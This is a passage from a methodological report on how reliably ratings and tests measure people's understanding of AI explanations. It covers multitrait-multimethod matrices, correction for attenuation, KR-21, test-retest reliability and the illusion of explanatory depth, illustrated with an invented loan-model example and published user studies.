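If understanding has a variance of 1 among users with the same chart, and skill at reading charts has a variance of 9, scores have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. If a better chart raises everyone's understanding by 2 points, the groups' average scores also differ by 2 points, or 0.63 standard deviations, because random assignment balances chart-reading skill between them. This difference is about as large as the effect of useful explanations in the pension study, and an experiment as large as that study would very probably detect it.

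Within each group, however, scores correlate with understanding at only 1/√10, or 0.32. If the scores are normally distributed and the researcher picks two users from the same group, the higher scorer understands the model better only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The bank could sensibly use this test to choose between two charts, but not to decide which employees may overrule the model.

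In the pension study, people who were more satisfied with the practice section made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.39), although satisfaction ratings barely differed between useful and empty explanations. Participants gave these ratings only at the end, after the website had shown them their error and bonus for every test scenario. They already knew how well they had done, so the correlation may not mean that they could sense their own understanding.

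## Evidence from comparing different measures

Experiments compare groups, so researchers need another method to study differences between people. They give the same participants several measures and check whether those who score high on one also score high on the others. These correlations are easy to misread. Two ratings can correlate merely because both are ratings, and noise in one measure can weaken its correlation with another even when both are good.

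### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a construct and a method, both of which affect the scores. To separate the two effects, a researcher measures at least two constructs with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

Suppose the bank wants to measure how well users understand the loan model and how much they trust it. Users rate their own understanding and trust on questionnaires. They also predict the model's decisions on twenty files, which tests their understanding, and bet part of a bonus on its next decisions being sound, which measures their trust. The table gives invented correlations among the four measures, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

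| | Rated understanding | Rated trust | Predictions (understanding) | Bets (trust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | (0.85) | | | |
| Rated trust | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Predictions (understanding) | 0.42 | 0.13 | (0.74) | |
| Bets (trust) | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.40 | (0.74) |

For convergent validity, two measures of the same construct should correlate clearly above zero even though their methods differ. Here both of these correlations are 0.42. Campbell and Fiske add three requirements for discriminant validity:

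- The same-construct correlations should exceed those between measures that share neither construct nor method. Here 0.42 exceeds 0.13.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different constructs that share a method. Here 0.42 is well below the 0.60 between the two ratings, and only just above the 0.40 between predictions and bets.
- The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Two constructs have only one relation between them, so the bank would need a third construct, such as satisfaction, to look for a pattern.

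The bank's ratings fail this test because users' ratings of their understanding correlate more strongly with their ratings of trust than with how well they predict the model's output.

Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

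The bank's invented figures come from a simple model, in which every variable has a variance of 1:

score = a × construct + b × method + error

For ratings, a is 0.6 and b is 0.7, so the construct accounts for 36% of the variance (0.6 squared) and a general habit of giving high ratings for 49%. For predictions and bets, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, where the method factor might be effort. Understanding and trust correlate at 0.30, and the other influences are unrelated. The correlations follow:

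- same construct, different methods: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- different constructs, both ratings: 0.6² × 0.30 + 0.7² = 0.60
- different constructs, both behavioural: 0.7² × 0.30 + 0.5² = 0.40
- different constructs, different methods: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.13

A researcher who used only ratings would therefore find a correlation of 0.60 between two constructs that really correlate at 0.30, and a correlation of 0.49 between two unrelated constructs. The researcher could not detect this inflation from the ratings' reliability of 0.85, because that figure includes the 49% of variance that comes from the rating habit.

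Campbell and Fiske also describe a problem that could affect many studies of explanations. Suppose a theory predicts that construct A is related to B but not to C. If a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by behaviour, method variance alone can produce the expected result. Studies that measure several constructs with a single method have a different weakness. Naveed and colleagues, for example, calculated their HTMT ratios from ratings alone, so they could not separate overlap between the constructs from overlap due to the method. Tests of AI systems have similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied the logic of the matrix to 56 benchmarks and found, in a subset, that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did.

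Even good measures rarely agree closely when they use different methods. Campbell and Fiske examined an assessment of clinical psychologists that they considered typical of the best personality ratings of their time. For the most valid traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.46. A correlation of 0.4 between rated understanding and forward simulation would therefore be respectable.

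### A sentiment classifier with and without noise

The second study by Schuff and colleagues contains much of such a matrix. It measured predictability with both ratings and a behavioural measure, but trust only with ratings. Its participants, 200 crowdworkers, learned how a program classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative.

The program looks up a score for each word in a sentiment dictionary, adds the scores, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. It makes systematic mistakes because it cannot handle negation properly. For example, it classifies "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive. Schuff and colleagues chose such a simple program so that the explanations would show exactly how it worked.

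They assigned 25 people to each of eight groups. Six groups used the ordinary program. Two of these saw a heatmap over the words, two saw a bar chart of the words' importance, and two saw no explanation. One group in each pair also had an interactive page where they could enter their own sentences. The other two groups saw no explanations and used a noisy version of the program, which added a medium or large random amount to each word's score.

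All participants first saw the program's decisions on 20 reviews, half of which it got wrong. They then predicted its decisions on 20 test sentences, and it got half of those wrong too. Knowing English was therefore not enough to do well, because a person who judged every sentence correctly and assumed that the program would agree would score only 50%. Finally, participants filled in four questionnaires: the perceived predictability scale, SIPA, a scale of trust in the system, and a need for cognition scale, which measures how much people enjoy thinking.

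| Measure | Correlation with perceived predictability |
|---|---|
| SIPA (felt transparency, understandability and predictability) | 0.856 |
| Trust in the system | 0.558 |
| Need for cognition | 0.248 |
| Time spent on the predictions | 0.109 |
| Correct predictions | 0.050 |

How well people felt they could predict the program (perceived predictability) and how well they actually predicted it come closest here to being one construct measured in two ways, but they had the lowest correlation in the table. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, which rules out even a moderate linear relation across the whole sample. Perceived predictability was more closely related to need for cognition, a trait that has nothing to do with the program, than to correct predictions.

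The design also affected the two measures differently. Among people without the interactive page, those who saw heatmaps rated predictability about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw bar charts (p = 0.010), although both displays contained the same information. Explanation format had no significant effect on correct predictions (p = 0.24). The published coefficients imply that correct predictions fell by about 15 percentage points with medium noise and 17 with high noise, but noise did not significantly change ratings of predictability (p = 0.67).

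The result for correct predictions is convincing, since a noisy program is harder to learn from examples. The results for ratings are less certain, because the statistical model adjusted for trust and SIPA scores, which participants gave after seeing the explanations. Suppose heatmaps lowered trust but left perceived predictability unchanged. People with less trust usually find a system less predictable, so the heatmap group's predictability ratings would look high for its level of trust, and the adjusted model would wrongly show that heatmaps raised them. Heatmaps were associated with lower trust than bar charts (p = 0.005), in a model that adjusted for perceived predictability. Similarly, if noise lowered both SIPA scores and predictability ratings, adjusting for SIPA could hide the effect on predictability. Comparing the unadjusted group averages would avoid both problems.

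The interactive page is even harder to evaluate. About a fifth of the people who had access to it never used it, and Schuff and colleagues grouped them with the people who had no access. This comparison is between people who chose to explore the program and people who did not, so the groups may also have differed in curiosity or effort.

### A model in which ratings predicted correctness

Schuff and colleagues also analysed correct predictions with a generalised additive model, a form of regression that can fit a curve for each predictor instead of a straight line. In this model, people who rated the program as more predictable made moderately more correct predictions (p = 0.01). People who trusted it more made fewer (p < 0.01), and people who took longer made more (p = 0.02). SIPA scores had no detectable relation to correctness (p = 0.85), even though they correlated strongly with perceived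 predictability.

How can a rating that correlates at 0.05 with correctness predict it in this model? Part of the answer may be the curves, as Schuff and colleagues suggest. Another part may be the adjustment for trust. In an ordinary regression with perceived predictability and trust as the only predictors, the standardised coefficient for predictability is:

coefficient = (r_pc − r_pt × r_tc) / (1 − r_pt²)

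Here r_pc is the correlation between perceived predictability and correctness, r_pt the correlation between perceived predictability and trust, and r_tc the correlation between trust and correctness. The study gives 0.05 for r_pc and 0.558 for r_pt. If r_tc were −0.25, an invented but plausible value, the coefficient would be (0.05 + 0.14)/0.69, or about 0.28. Among people with equal trust, those who found the program more predictable would then predict it noticeably better, even though the overall correlation between perceived predictability and correctness is near zero.

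One explanation is that both questionnaires partly measure how favourably people view the program. Holding trust constant would then remove some of that impression from the predictability rating, leaving a part more closely related to what people learned. The rating would contain some information about understanding, but the average rating alone would not show it.

Schuff and colleagues report that perceived predictability predicts correctness (p = 0.01) but correctness does not predict perceived predictability (p = 0.14). This asymmetry probably means little. In a linear regression that controlled for the same variables, the two tests would give identical p-values, so the difference comes from how the models fit the curves and does not show which influences the other. Since the two tests address nearly the same question, their p-values together provide modest evidence that these ratings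 track individual differences in understanding.

Schuff and colleagues contrast their result with that of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, in which ratings of whether an explanation showed the system's reasons did not predict users' correctness. They also cite a study by Andrew Silva and colleagues in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy.

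### Method variance or a separate feeling of understanding

Shared method variance could explain why the ratings agreed with each other more than with behaviour. This explanation has at least two versions, and the evidence bears on them differently.

One possible explanation for the correlation of 0.558 between predictability and trust is that some people tick high numbers on any questionnaire. This habit should raise all the correlations between scales that score agreement in the same direction. But trust and need for cognition correlated at only 0.118, so the habit was probably weak in this sample and cannot account for the higher correlation.

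In the second version, people form a general impression of the program and rate everything about it accordingly, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske mention an early case from 1920, in which the psychologist Edward Thorndike found it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. A halo would raise the correlations among SIPA, trust and perceived predictability but leave those with need for cognition mostly unchanged, which is roughly what happened. A halo alone would not explain why the two SIPA items on predictability correlated more closely with trust (0.447) than did those on transparency (0.318) or understandability (0.351), so participants did respond to the items' content.

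Schuff and colleagues favour a different interpretation, that feeling able to predict a system and being able to predict it are separate constructs. They compare this to a study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. The students apparently took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. Teachers who measured only learning would not have discovered why students disliked the active classes.

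A separate feeling could also explain why noise did not affect ratings here, although inconsistency had affected them in the earlier study with coloured shapes. Participants in that study had no prior opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A, so they had to rely on what they had seen. In this study, participants could already tell whether a restaurant review was favourable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they mistook this ability for knowledge of the program, a form of the illusion of explanatory depth.

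The different effects of format and noise fit both interpretations. If a rating consists of understanding plus a general impression, an attractive display can raise the impression while noise reduces what people learn. The same results would appear if the rating measured a feeling with its own causes. To decide between them, a researcher would have to measure the feeling without a questionnaire, such as by letting users bet on their own predictions or choose when to stop studying examples. If users with high ratings also bet more and stopped sooner, whether or not their predictions were right, the rating would reflect a feeling that affects behaviour and not just the way people fill in scales.

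Whether a response pattern counts as method or construct depends on the purpose of the measurement. Campbell and Fiske observed that one tester may want to remove a response habit that another wants to measure as a trait. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this and recommends treating method effects in the multitrait-multimethod matrix as potentially meaningful. A company that wants to know why customers abandon its loan tool has good reason to measure how well they feel they understand it. But for a researcher who claims that users understood the model, that rating is a poor substitute for a test, whether it is treated as a method effect or as a separate trait.

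### Ease of understanding and tested comprehension

Ratings and tests sometimes agree. An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), found that people rated explanations as easier to understand when they understood them better. The 200 participants saw four explanations of models that predicted disease risk: a chart of feature importance, a decision surface (a map of how the prediction changes with two of the features), a counterfactual, and a display of the model itself.

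For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the information needed to judge only one of them, so the right answer to the other was always "impossible to infer". For example, a chart of each feature's overall importance does not show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the decision surface and 68% with feature importance, compared with 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model display. They also rated the decision surface and feature importance as significantly easier to understand than the other two. For these statements, a designer who chose the explanation by its ratings would therefore have picked one of the two with the highest accuracy.

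But these are averages for four types of explanation, so they do not show that the people who found an explanation easiest understood it best. Ease was also a poor guide to the other half of the test, which measured whether participants recognised what they could not infer from an explanation. They did so most often with counterfactuals (39%), one of the explanations they found harder, and significantly less often with the decision surface and feature importance.

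Confidence in individual answers showed a similar split. On statements that the explanation could settle, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly, for all four types. On statements it could not settle, people who answered correctly were less confident, significantly so for feature importance and the model display. Xuan and colleagues checked whether unsure people had chosen "cannot infer" as a way out and happened to be right. The least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times in eight questions compared with 1.88.

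Participants who did better on the half of the test about what the explanations stated were not significantly better on the half about recognising what the explanations left out (p = 0.10). Each half had only four questions, so noise could have hidden a relation. Still, performance measures can disagree, so a low correlation between a rating and one test does not necessarily mean the rating is invalid.

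### Judged and tested comprehension in reading

Research on reading has a much longer record of comparing what people think they understand with what they can show. Dunlosky and Rawson (2019), in *Improving Students’ Metacomprehension Accuracy*, review more than eighty studies. Participants usually read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. Researchers correlate each person's predictions with their test scores, then average the correlations across people. Without special training or support, the average is only about 0.24.

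Unlike the correlation in the study of restaurant reviews, this one shows whether a reader can tell which texts they understood better, not whether readers with higher ratings understood more than other readers. A constant habit of rating high or low cannot affect the result, because adding two points to every one of a reader's predictions leaves the correlation across texts unchanged. The weak agreement in reading research therefore cannot come from some people rating more generously than others.

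Readers may also be judging something other than what the test measures. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede varied what kind of test readers expected (*The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*). When readers expected a memory test, or were not told what to expect, their judgements better predicted their performance on memory questions. Similarly, a user who looks at the loan chart and rates their understanding as 6 out of 7 may be correctly judging that they could recall which bar was longest. Such ratings would then correlate with scores on a quiz about the chart but not with scores on forward simulation.

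Findings about reading apply only partly to AI explanations, because a text contains most of what its test covers, whereas users of an AI model usually have to work out its behaviour from an explanation and some examples. The reading research does show that weak agreement between judged and tested understanding is common well outside explainable AI, so researchers should not assume that it comes from poorly written rating items.

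### How much of the disagreement is noise

Random error lowers correlations. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is then:

observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives the correction for attenuation, an estimate of how strongly the true scores correlate:

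corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

In the restaurant review study, perceived predictability had a reliability of 0.874, but Schuff and colleagues report no reliability for correct predictions. By the formula, an observed correlation of 0.05 would reflect a strong true-score correlation of 0.5 only if the reliability of correct predictions were about 0.01. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.19, that reliability would have to be as low as 0.17. Noise in the scores is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the weak correlation. The mixture of groups may have contributed, because random variation in the program lowered correct predictions in two of the eight groups without a matching change in ratings.

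Correcting for unreliability does not remove method variance. In the 1934 study, the word-association test of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, and correcting for this raises its correlation with classmates' ratings from 0.13 to about 0.27. But the correction also raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, from 0.74 to about 0.91. Marsh and colleagues recommend using a statistical model to correct every correlation in the matrix for error, and then testing formally whether the same-construct correlations exceed the rest.

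Noise is a more serious possibility in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where ratings correlated with forward simulation only when explanations were fully correct. Many participants with less correct explanations were close to guessing, and guesses are unreliable. For a test of k questions marked right or wrong, researchers can estimate reliability from just the mean number correct (M) and the variance of the number correct (s²), using a formula called KR-21 after the psychologists Kuder and Richardson:

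KR-21 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − M × (k − M) / (k × s²))

The term M × (k − M)/k is the variance expected if everyone had the same chance of answering each question correctly. KR-21 compares this with the actual variance. With fully correct explanations, participants averaged 13.8 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 4.74. Equal chances would give a variance of 13.8 × 6.2/20, or 4.28, but the actual variance was 22.5. Chance accounts for about 19% of that, so KR-21 is 20/19 × (1 − 0.19), or 0.85.

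The reliabilities in the next table were calculated for this report from the published means and standard deviations. Baer and colleagues did not report them. In the group with fully correct explanations, the highest correlation between a rating and accuracy was 0.43. The last column shows how far this correlation would fall in the other groups if only the reliability of the test changed.

| Correctness | Mean correct out of 20 | Standard deviation | KR-21 | Correlation expected from noise alone |
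|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.8 | 4.7 | 0.85 | 0.43 (observed) |
| 85% | 12.5 | 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 10.9 | 2.6 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 10.5 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

For the 85% group, for example, the expected value is 0.43 × √(0.67/0.85), or 0.38. The reliability of the same kind of test fell from respectable to very poor because hardly anyone in the two lowest groups learned the rule, which left few real differences between people to detect. Campbell and Fiske warned that a sample with a narrow range on a construct lowers both reliabilities and correlations.

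In the 55% group, the expected correlation of 0.21 is too small to distinguish from zero with 48 people, so the near-zero values are not evidence that ratings were no longer related to understanding. In the 85% group, the expected correlation was 0.38, but most of the observed correlations were near zero. If the true correlation were 0.38, fewer than 1 in 100 samples of 51 people would give a correlation of zero or below. Noise in the test therefore does not seem enough to explain the drop in this group.

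This conclusion depends on several assumptions. KR-21 assumes that all the questions are equally difficult and that their errors are unrelated. Baer and colleagues say that some curves may have been ambiguous, because random peaks and valleys could mask the real one. If the curves differed in difficulty, KR-21 underestimates reliability. If they differed by similar amounts in every group, accounting for this would raise the estimate most in the groups whose scores varied least. The expected correlations in the less correct groups would then be somewhat higher, making noise an even less likely explanation. The calculation also assumes that the ratings were equally reliable in all groups. Baer and colleagues used rank correlations, to which the attenuation formula applies only approximately.

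The starting correlation of 0.43 is the larger source of uncertainty. With 51 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.63, so the expected correlation in the 85% group could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.56. It was also the highest of five correlations, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Starting from the lowest, 0.28, the expected correlation is 0.25, and a result near zero would not be surprising. A study would need about 100 people in each group, twice as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true correlations of 0.38 and zero.

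## Evidence from repeated testing

Cronbach's alpha and KR-21 estimate reliability from a single sitting, so they miss errors that affect the whole sitting. A tired user may do badly on all twenty loan files, and this would count as a real difference in understanding under both formulas. Researchers can detect such errors by testing the same people again. But people may learn or forget between sittings, and a single correlation between the two sets of scores cannot separate real change from error.

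### Rank order and level

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores of the same people on two occasions. If their true scores stay the same and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between the sittings equals the reliability:

correlation(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) / Var(X)

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses this ratio to check automatic measures of explanations by computing each measure twice for the same items. Unlike these items, people can learn or forget things between tests, which can change their true scores. If that happens and the test is equally reliable both times, the attenuation formula gives a retest correlation equal to the correlation between the two sets of true scores multiplied by the reliability.

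A retest correlation of 0.60 could come from a test with a reliability of 0.60 and users whose true scores did not change, or from a test with a reliability of 0.90 and users whose true scores on the two dates correlate at 0.67.

Correlations also ignore changes that affect everyone equally. Suppose five employees take the loan test twice, and each gains ten percentage points.

| Employee | First sitting | Second sitting |
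|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 80% |
| E | 80% | 90% |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because every employee's score rose by the same amount. But if the bank requires a score of 80% before an employee may overrule the model, one employee passes the first time and two pass the second time.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can take the change in level into account. It is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, and the absolute-agreement version counts a general rise or fall as disagreement:

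ICC = Var(people) / (Var(people) + Var(occasions) + Var(error))

Here the variance between people is 250, the variance between occasions is 50 and there is no error, so the ICC is 250/300, or 0.83. The consistency version leaves out the variance between occasions, so it is 1. In a more uniform group with first scores of 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64%, the variance between people is only 10. The same ten-point gain lowers absolute agreement to 10/60, or 0.17, although people keep the same rank order.

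### Published retests

Researchers very rarely retest the same people on measures of how well they understand an AI explanation. Schuff and colleagues, for example, tested their predictability scale on two separate samples but did not retest anyone. A search of preprints found no retests for forward simulation, counterfactual simulation or comprehension quizzes, though medical and psychological journals may contain some.

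The search found one retest of a related questionnaire, the XEQ. Wijekoon and colleagues had 35 people rate their experience of a chatbot that recommends university courses, and again four weeks later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.756, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.87. In one of the 18 items, users rate whether the experience improved their understanding of how the AI works, but others concern satisfaction, trust or timing, and no item tests what users know.

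Wijekoon and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.861, which seems to be the reliability of the average of the two sittings. If two sittings correlate at r, their average has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), and an r of 0.756 gives 0.861. The reliability of one sitting is therefore about 0.76. The ICC is a consistency coefficient, so it does not show whether ratings rose or fell overall.

Part of the stability may come from the chatbot. The retest used both a good version and a deliberately poor one, and in the full pilot study the good versions scored about 13 points higher out of 90. People who saw the good version would tend to give higher ratings both times, which raises the correlation. If half of the 35 people saw each version, the correlation among people who saw the same one would be about 0.72 according to the study's t-test, or 0.57 according to its reported effect size. (The two published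 figures do not agree.)

A useful comparison is the 13-item scale of people's habits with AI that Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. The items cover whether people check what an AI tells them, want to learn how it works, and reflect on the consequences of relying on it. The researchers retested 92 people after one week and a different group of 122 after two weeks.

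| Interval | People | Correlation | ICC, absolute agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 92 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Two weeks | 122 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

The ICC matches the correlation, so average scores can hardly have changed. The lower figure after two weeks doesn't show that the trait fades, because a difference this small between two groups of this size could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). Single items were much less stable than the total, with ICCs as low as 0.36 after two weeks. In another of the paper's samples, the scale had an alpha of 0.92. The gap between 0.92 and 0.70 may partly reflect moods and other passing influences, which alpha counts as true score. Another possible reason is that the retest samples were young adults in Singapore, who may have differed less from each other than the American adults in the other sample.

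A disposition such as the habit of checking sources should be steadier than knowledge of one AI system, because people develop it over years and an ordinary week does little to change it. A user who learned about the loan model from a chart twenty minutes ago may forget half of it by next week, or may use the model daily and learn much more. A retest correlation of 0.50 would therefore be disappointing for a scale of habits, but a good test of the loan model could produce it if users' knowledge changed at different rates.

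### Learning and forgetting

People do not necessarily come to understand a system just by using it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes Todd Kulesza and colleagues' study of a music recommender. Participants who received an introduction to how the recommender worked soon built sound mental models, while the others still had not done so after five days. In a study like this, scores might change a lot in the first hour and very little during the rest of the week.

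Learning took longer in *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), in which twelve people with scientific or technical expertise used an AI tool for writing social media posts about science in ten sessions over three weeks. They needed 4.27 sessions on average to become familiar with the tool, after which they could anticipate its outputs and their mental models stayed the same. They also rated it 12.1% more useful after this phase than before. The study relied on surveys, observations and interviews, so it did not measure how accurately people could predict the tool. Its results suggest that testing people after the sixth and tenth sessions would give a fairer estimate of reliability than testing them after the second and sixth, an interval that would include much of the learning.

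Users lose some of their apparent understanding as soon as they can no longer see the explanation. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, asked 160 people to predict an AI's price estimates for houses that cost about $590,000 on average. The explanations assigned a dollar amount to each feature, such as $17,000 for each bathroom. In each of 30 trials, participants first predicted the AI's estimate from the house's features alone. They then saw the explanation and predicted again, and finally saw the AI's answer.

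| Explanation format | Average error without the explanation | Average error with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One set of amounts for all houses | $270,100 | $145,100 |
| Three formats that adjusted the amounts to the house | $172,600 | $66,000 |

With the three adjusted formats, hiding the explanation made the error about 2.6 times as large. But this comparison exaggerates how much people forgot, because the visible explanation included its own estimate of the AI's price, and participants could do well by copying it. On an even mix of typical and unusual houses, copying would have given an average error of roughly $54,000, not far below participants' actual average of $66,000. The second prediction also came after a first attempt at the same house.

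Bo and colleagues therefore treat predictions made without the explanation as the deeper measure, which they call sustained understanding. They also asked participants to recall the amounts. For most features, recall did not differ significantly between formats. The incremental format teaches general amounts first and then a few adjustments for unusual houses. When participants recalled the fixed amount that the explanation adds to every estimate, this format led to errors $456,000 smaller than the single set of amounts and the explanations tailored to individual houses. Ratings of helpfulness and ease did not differ significantly between formats. The study took place in one session with a median length of 96 minutes, so the results concern memory over minutes, with constant practice.

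The same limit applies to *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025), in which a virtual robot explained to 24 students how their answers to ten questions affected its estimate of their willingness to take risks. Before the explanation, 15 students recalled a frightening event and nine recalled a happy one. Afterwards, the students named the features they remembered and said whether each had raised or lowered the estimate. The two groups remembered similar numbers of features (p = 0.69), although a study this small could miss even a large difference.

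Because of a programming error, the robot gave most students the wrong explanation of how their attitude to the future counted. Later, 80% of the 15 people in the frightened group repeated what the robot had told them, compared with 44% of the nine in the happy group. With so few people, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. If mood does affect such answers, it would add error to any retest in which people arrive in different moods.

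### Changes in standards, circumstances and the AI

A self-rating can change even if understanding does not, because people may change their idea of what understanding involves. Health researchers call this response shift. A patient who adapts to an illness may rate their quality of life as highly as before, because they now judge it by a different standard. In the loan example, a user might at first take "I understand how the AI decides" to mean that the chart is readable, and answer 6 out of 7. After seeing the model refuse several applicants for unexpected reasons, the user may take the statement to mean that they can foresee such refusals, and answer 4 despite having learned something.

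Ratings also depend on what has just happened. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, had students play patients who consulted a simulated diagnostic AI over six fictional weeks. The AI first gave the most likely diagnosis, which was wrong, and eventually identified coeliac disease. After each week, participants rated their satisfaction, their trust and the AI's accuracy, among other things. All the ratings changed significantly over time in both of the paper's experiments.

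In the second experiment, with 113 students, explanations with pictures or examples led to higher satisfaction than no explanation in weeks 3 and 4, when the first treatments were failing. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups in the first two weeks or the last two. Measuring satisfaction only at the end would have missed this difference. A low correlation between ratings in weeks 2 and 4 would not show that the scale was unreliable, since participants had good reason to change their minds. Forgetting probably had little effect, because the six "weeks" took about 20 minutes, with crosswords between them in the first experiment.

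That first experiment, with 80 students, also asked about understanding, but only at the end. One group had read an introduction explaining how the AI generally reaches a diagnosis and that its first answer can be wrong. Their weekly satisfaction was no higher than that of people who received no explanation, but at the end they agreed more strongly that they understood the AI's method of elimination (p = 0.002). Alam and Mueller did not test whether they understood it better, but the result is a reason not to use changes in satisfaction as a substitute for changes in felt understanding.

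The AI may change as well. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model between two sittings, and the new version reverses four of the twenty decisions at random. If users repeat their first answers exactly, one who got 16 files right the first time will get 13.6 right on average, and one who got 8 right will get 8.8. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8, although neither user has learned or forgotten anything. Users can also change an AI tool themselves. In the study by Long and colleagues, they could edit the instructions the tool sent to its language model, so by the third week they were not all using the same system.

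### Tests that change what people know

Taking a test can itself improve later performance, which psychologists call the testing effect. Recalling information usually strengthens memory of it more than rereading it does. A user who has to predict twenty loan decisions must recall how the model treats debt, and may remember it better a month later. If the second sitting uses the same files, the user may also remember individual answers. The testing effect may have contributed to the small rise in scores among users of the FairAware fairness dashboard.

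Tests can also change how well people think they understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain in writing how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots, probably because people can more easily tell whether they know a country's capital than whether they can fully explain how a lock works.

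Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. They tested 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowdworkers online. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of the default risk. The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A table showed each feature's effect on each prediction as a Shapley value, which is the feature's share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

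Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Chromik and colleagues suggest why Shapley values might lead users to overestimate their understanding. Users may turn a few explanations into a general rule that does not hold for other applicants. They may also know which features matter and assume they know how the model combines them, although Shapley values leave out much of how features interact.

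Warren and colleagues also demonstrated the illusion in 2023, using an AI that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, reports that explanations from a chatbot increase the illusion. The chatbot provided information but did not explain its own decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about explainable AI.

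The second, lower rating is not necessarily more accurate than the first. The attempt to explain may well show people gaps they had not noticed, but it may also change their standard or discourage them. Some studies also change the question between ratings. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, defines the illusion as the gap between people's rating of their ability to explain something and their later rating of the explanation they produced. Someone who understands a topic but writes badly could show a large gap without any illusion. The average rating can also fall without any change in rank order. If everyone's rating falls by one point, the ratings are no better or worse at identifying who understands more.

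Research on teaching suggests that the drop in ratings depends on what people do between them. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports two experiments with 244 and 175 physics students, each with a follow-up test. Tasks that had students apply an explainer video to new situations immediately reduced the illusion of understanding by 0.69 standard deviations. In the longer term, tasks that only had them remember the video worked about as well. Students who knew less beforehand were more prone to the illusion, so a retest may change their ratings more than other students' ratings and alter the rank order.

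Making predictions does not always correct the illusion. In the restaurant review study by Schuff and colleagues, people rated the program's predictability just after predicting its decisions. The noise made their predictions worse but did not significantly lower their ratings. People may need to see their mistakes, or try to explain the program's rule, before they revise their ratings.

The order of the measures matters because a rating given before a test may mean something different from one given after it, even when the wording is identical. In a retest, the second rating always comes after a test, because participants already took one in the first sitting.

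### The reliability paradox

Tests that detect group effects well can rank people poorly when people differ little. In 2018, the psychologists Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner called this the reliability paradox. They retested people on well-known laboratory tasks, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Nearly everyone is slower when word and colour conflict, so experiments detect the effect easily. But because people differ little in how much they slow down, random error makes up a large share of the measured differences between them.

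The table applies this to two invented groups who take a loan test with the same error variance. A better chart raises scores by 4 points out of 20 in both groups.

| | Uniform group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 1 | 12 |
| Variance of errors | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of the chart, in standard deviations | 1.8 | 1.0 |
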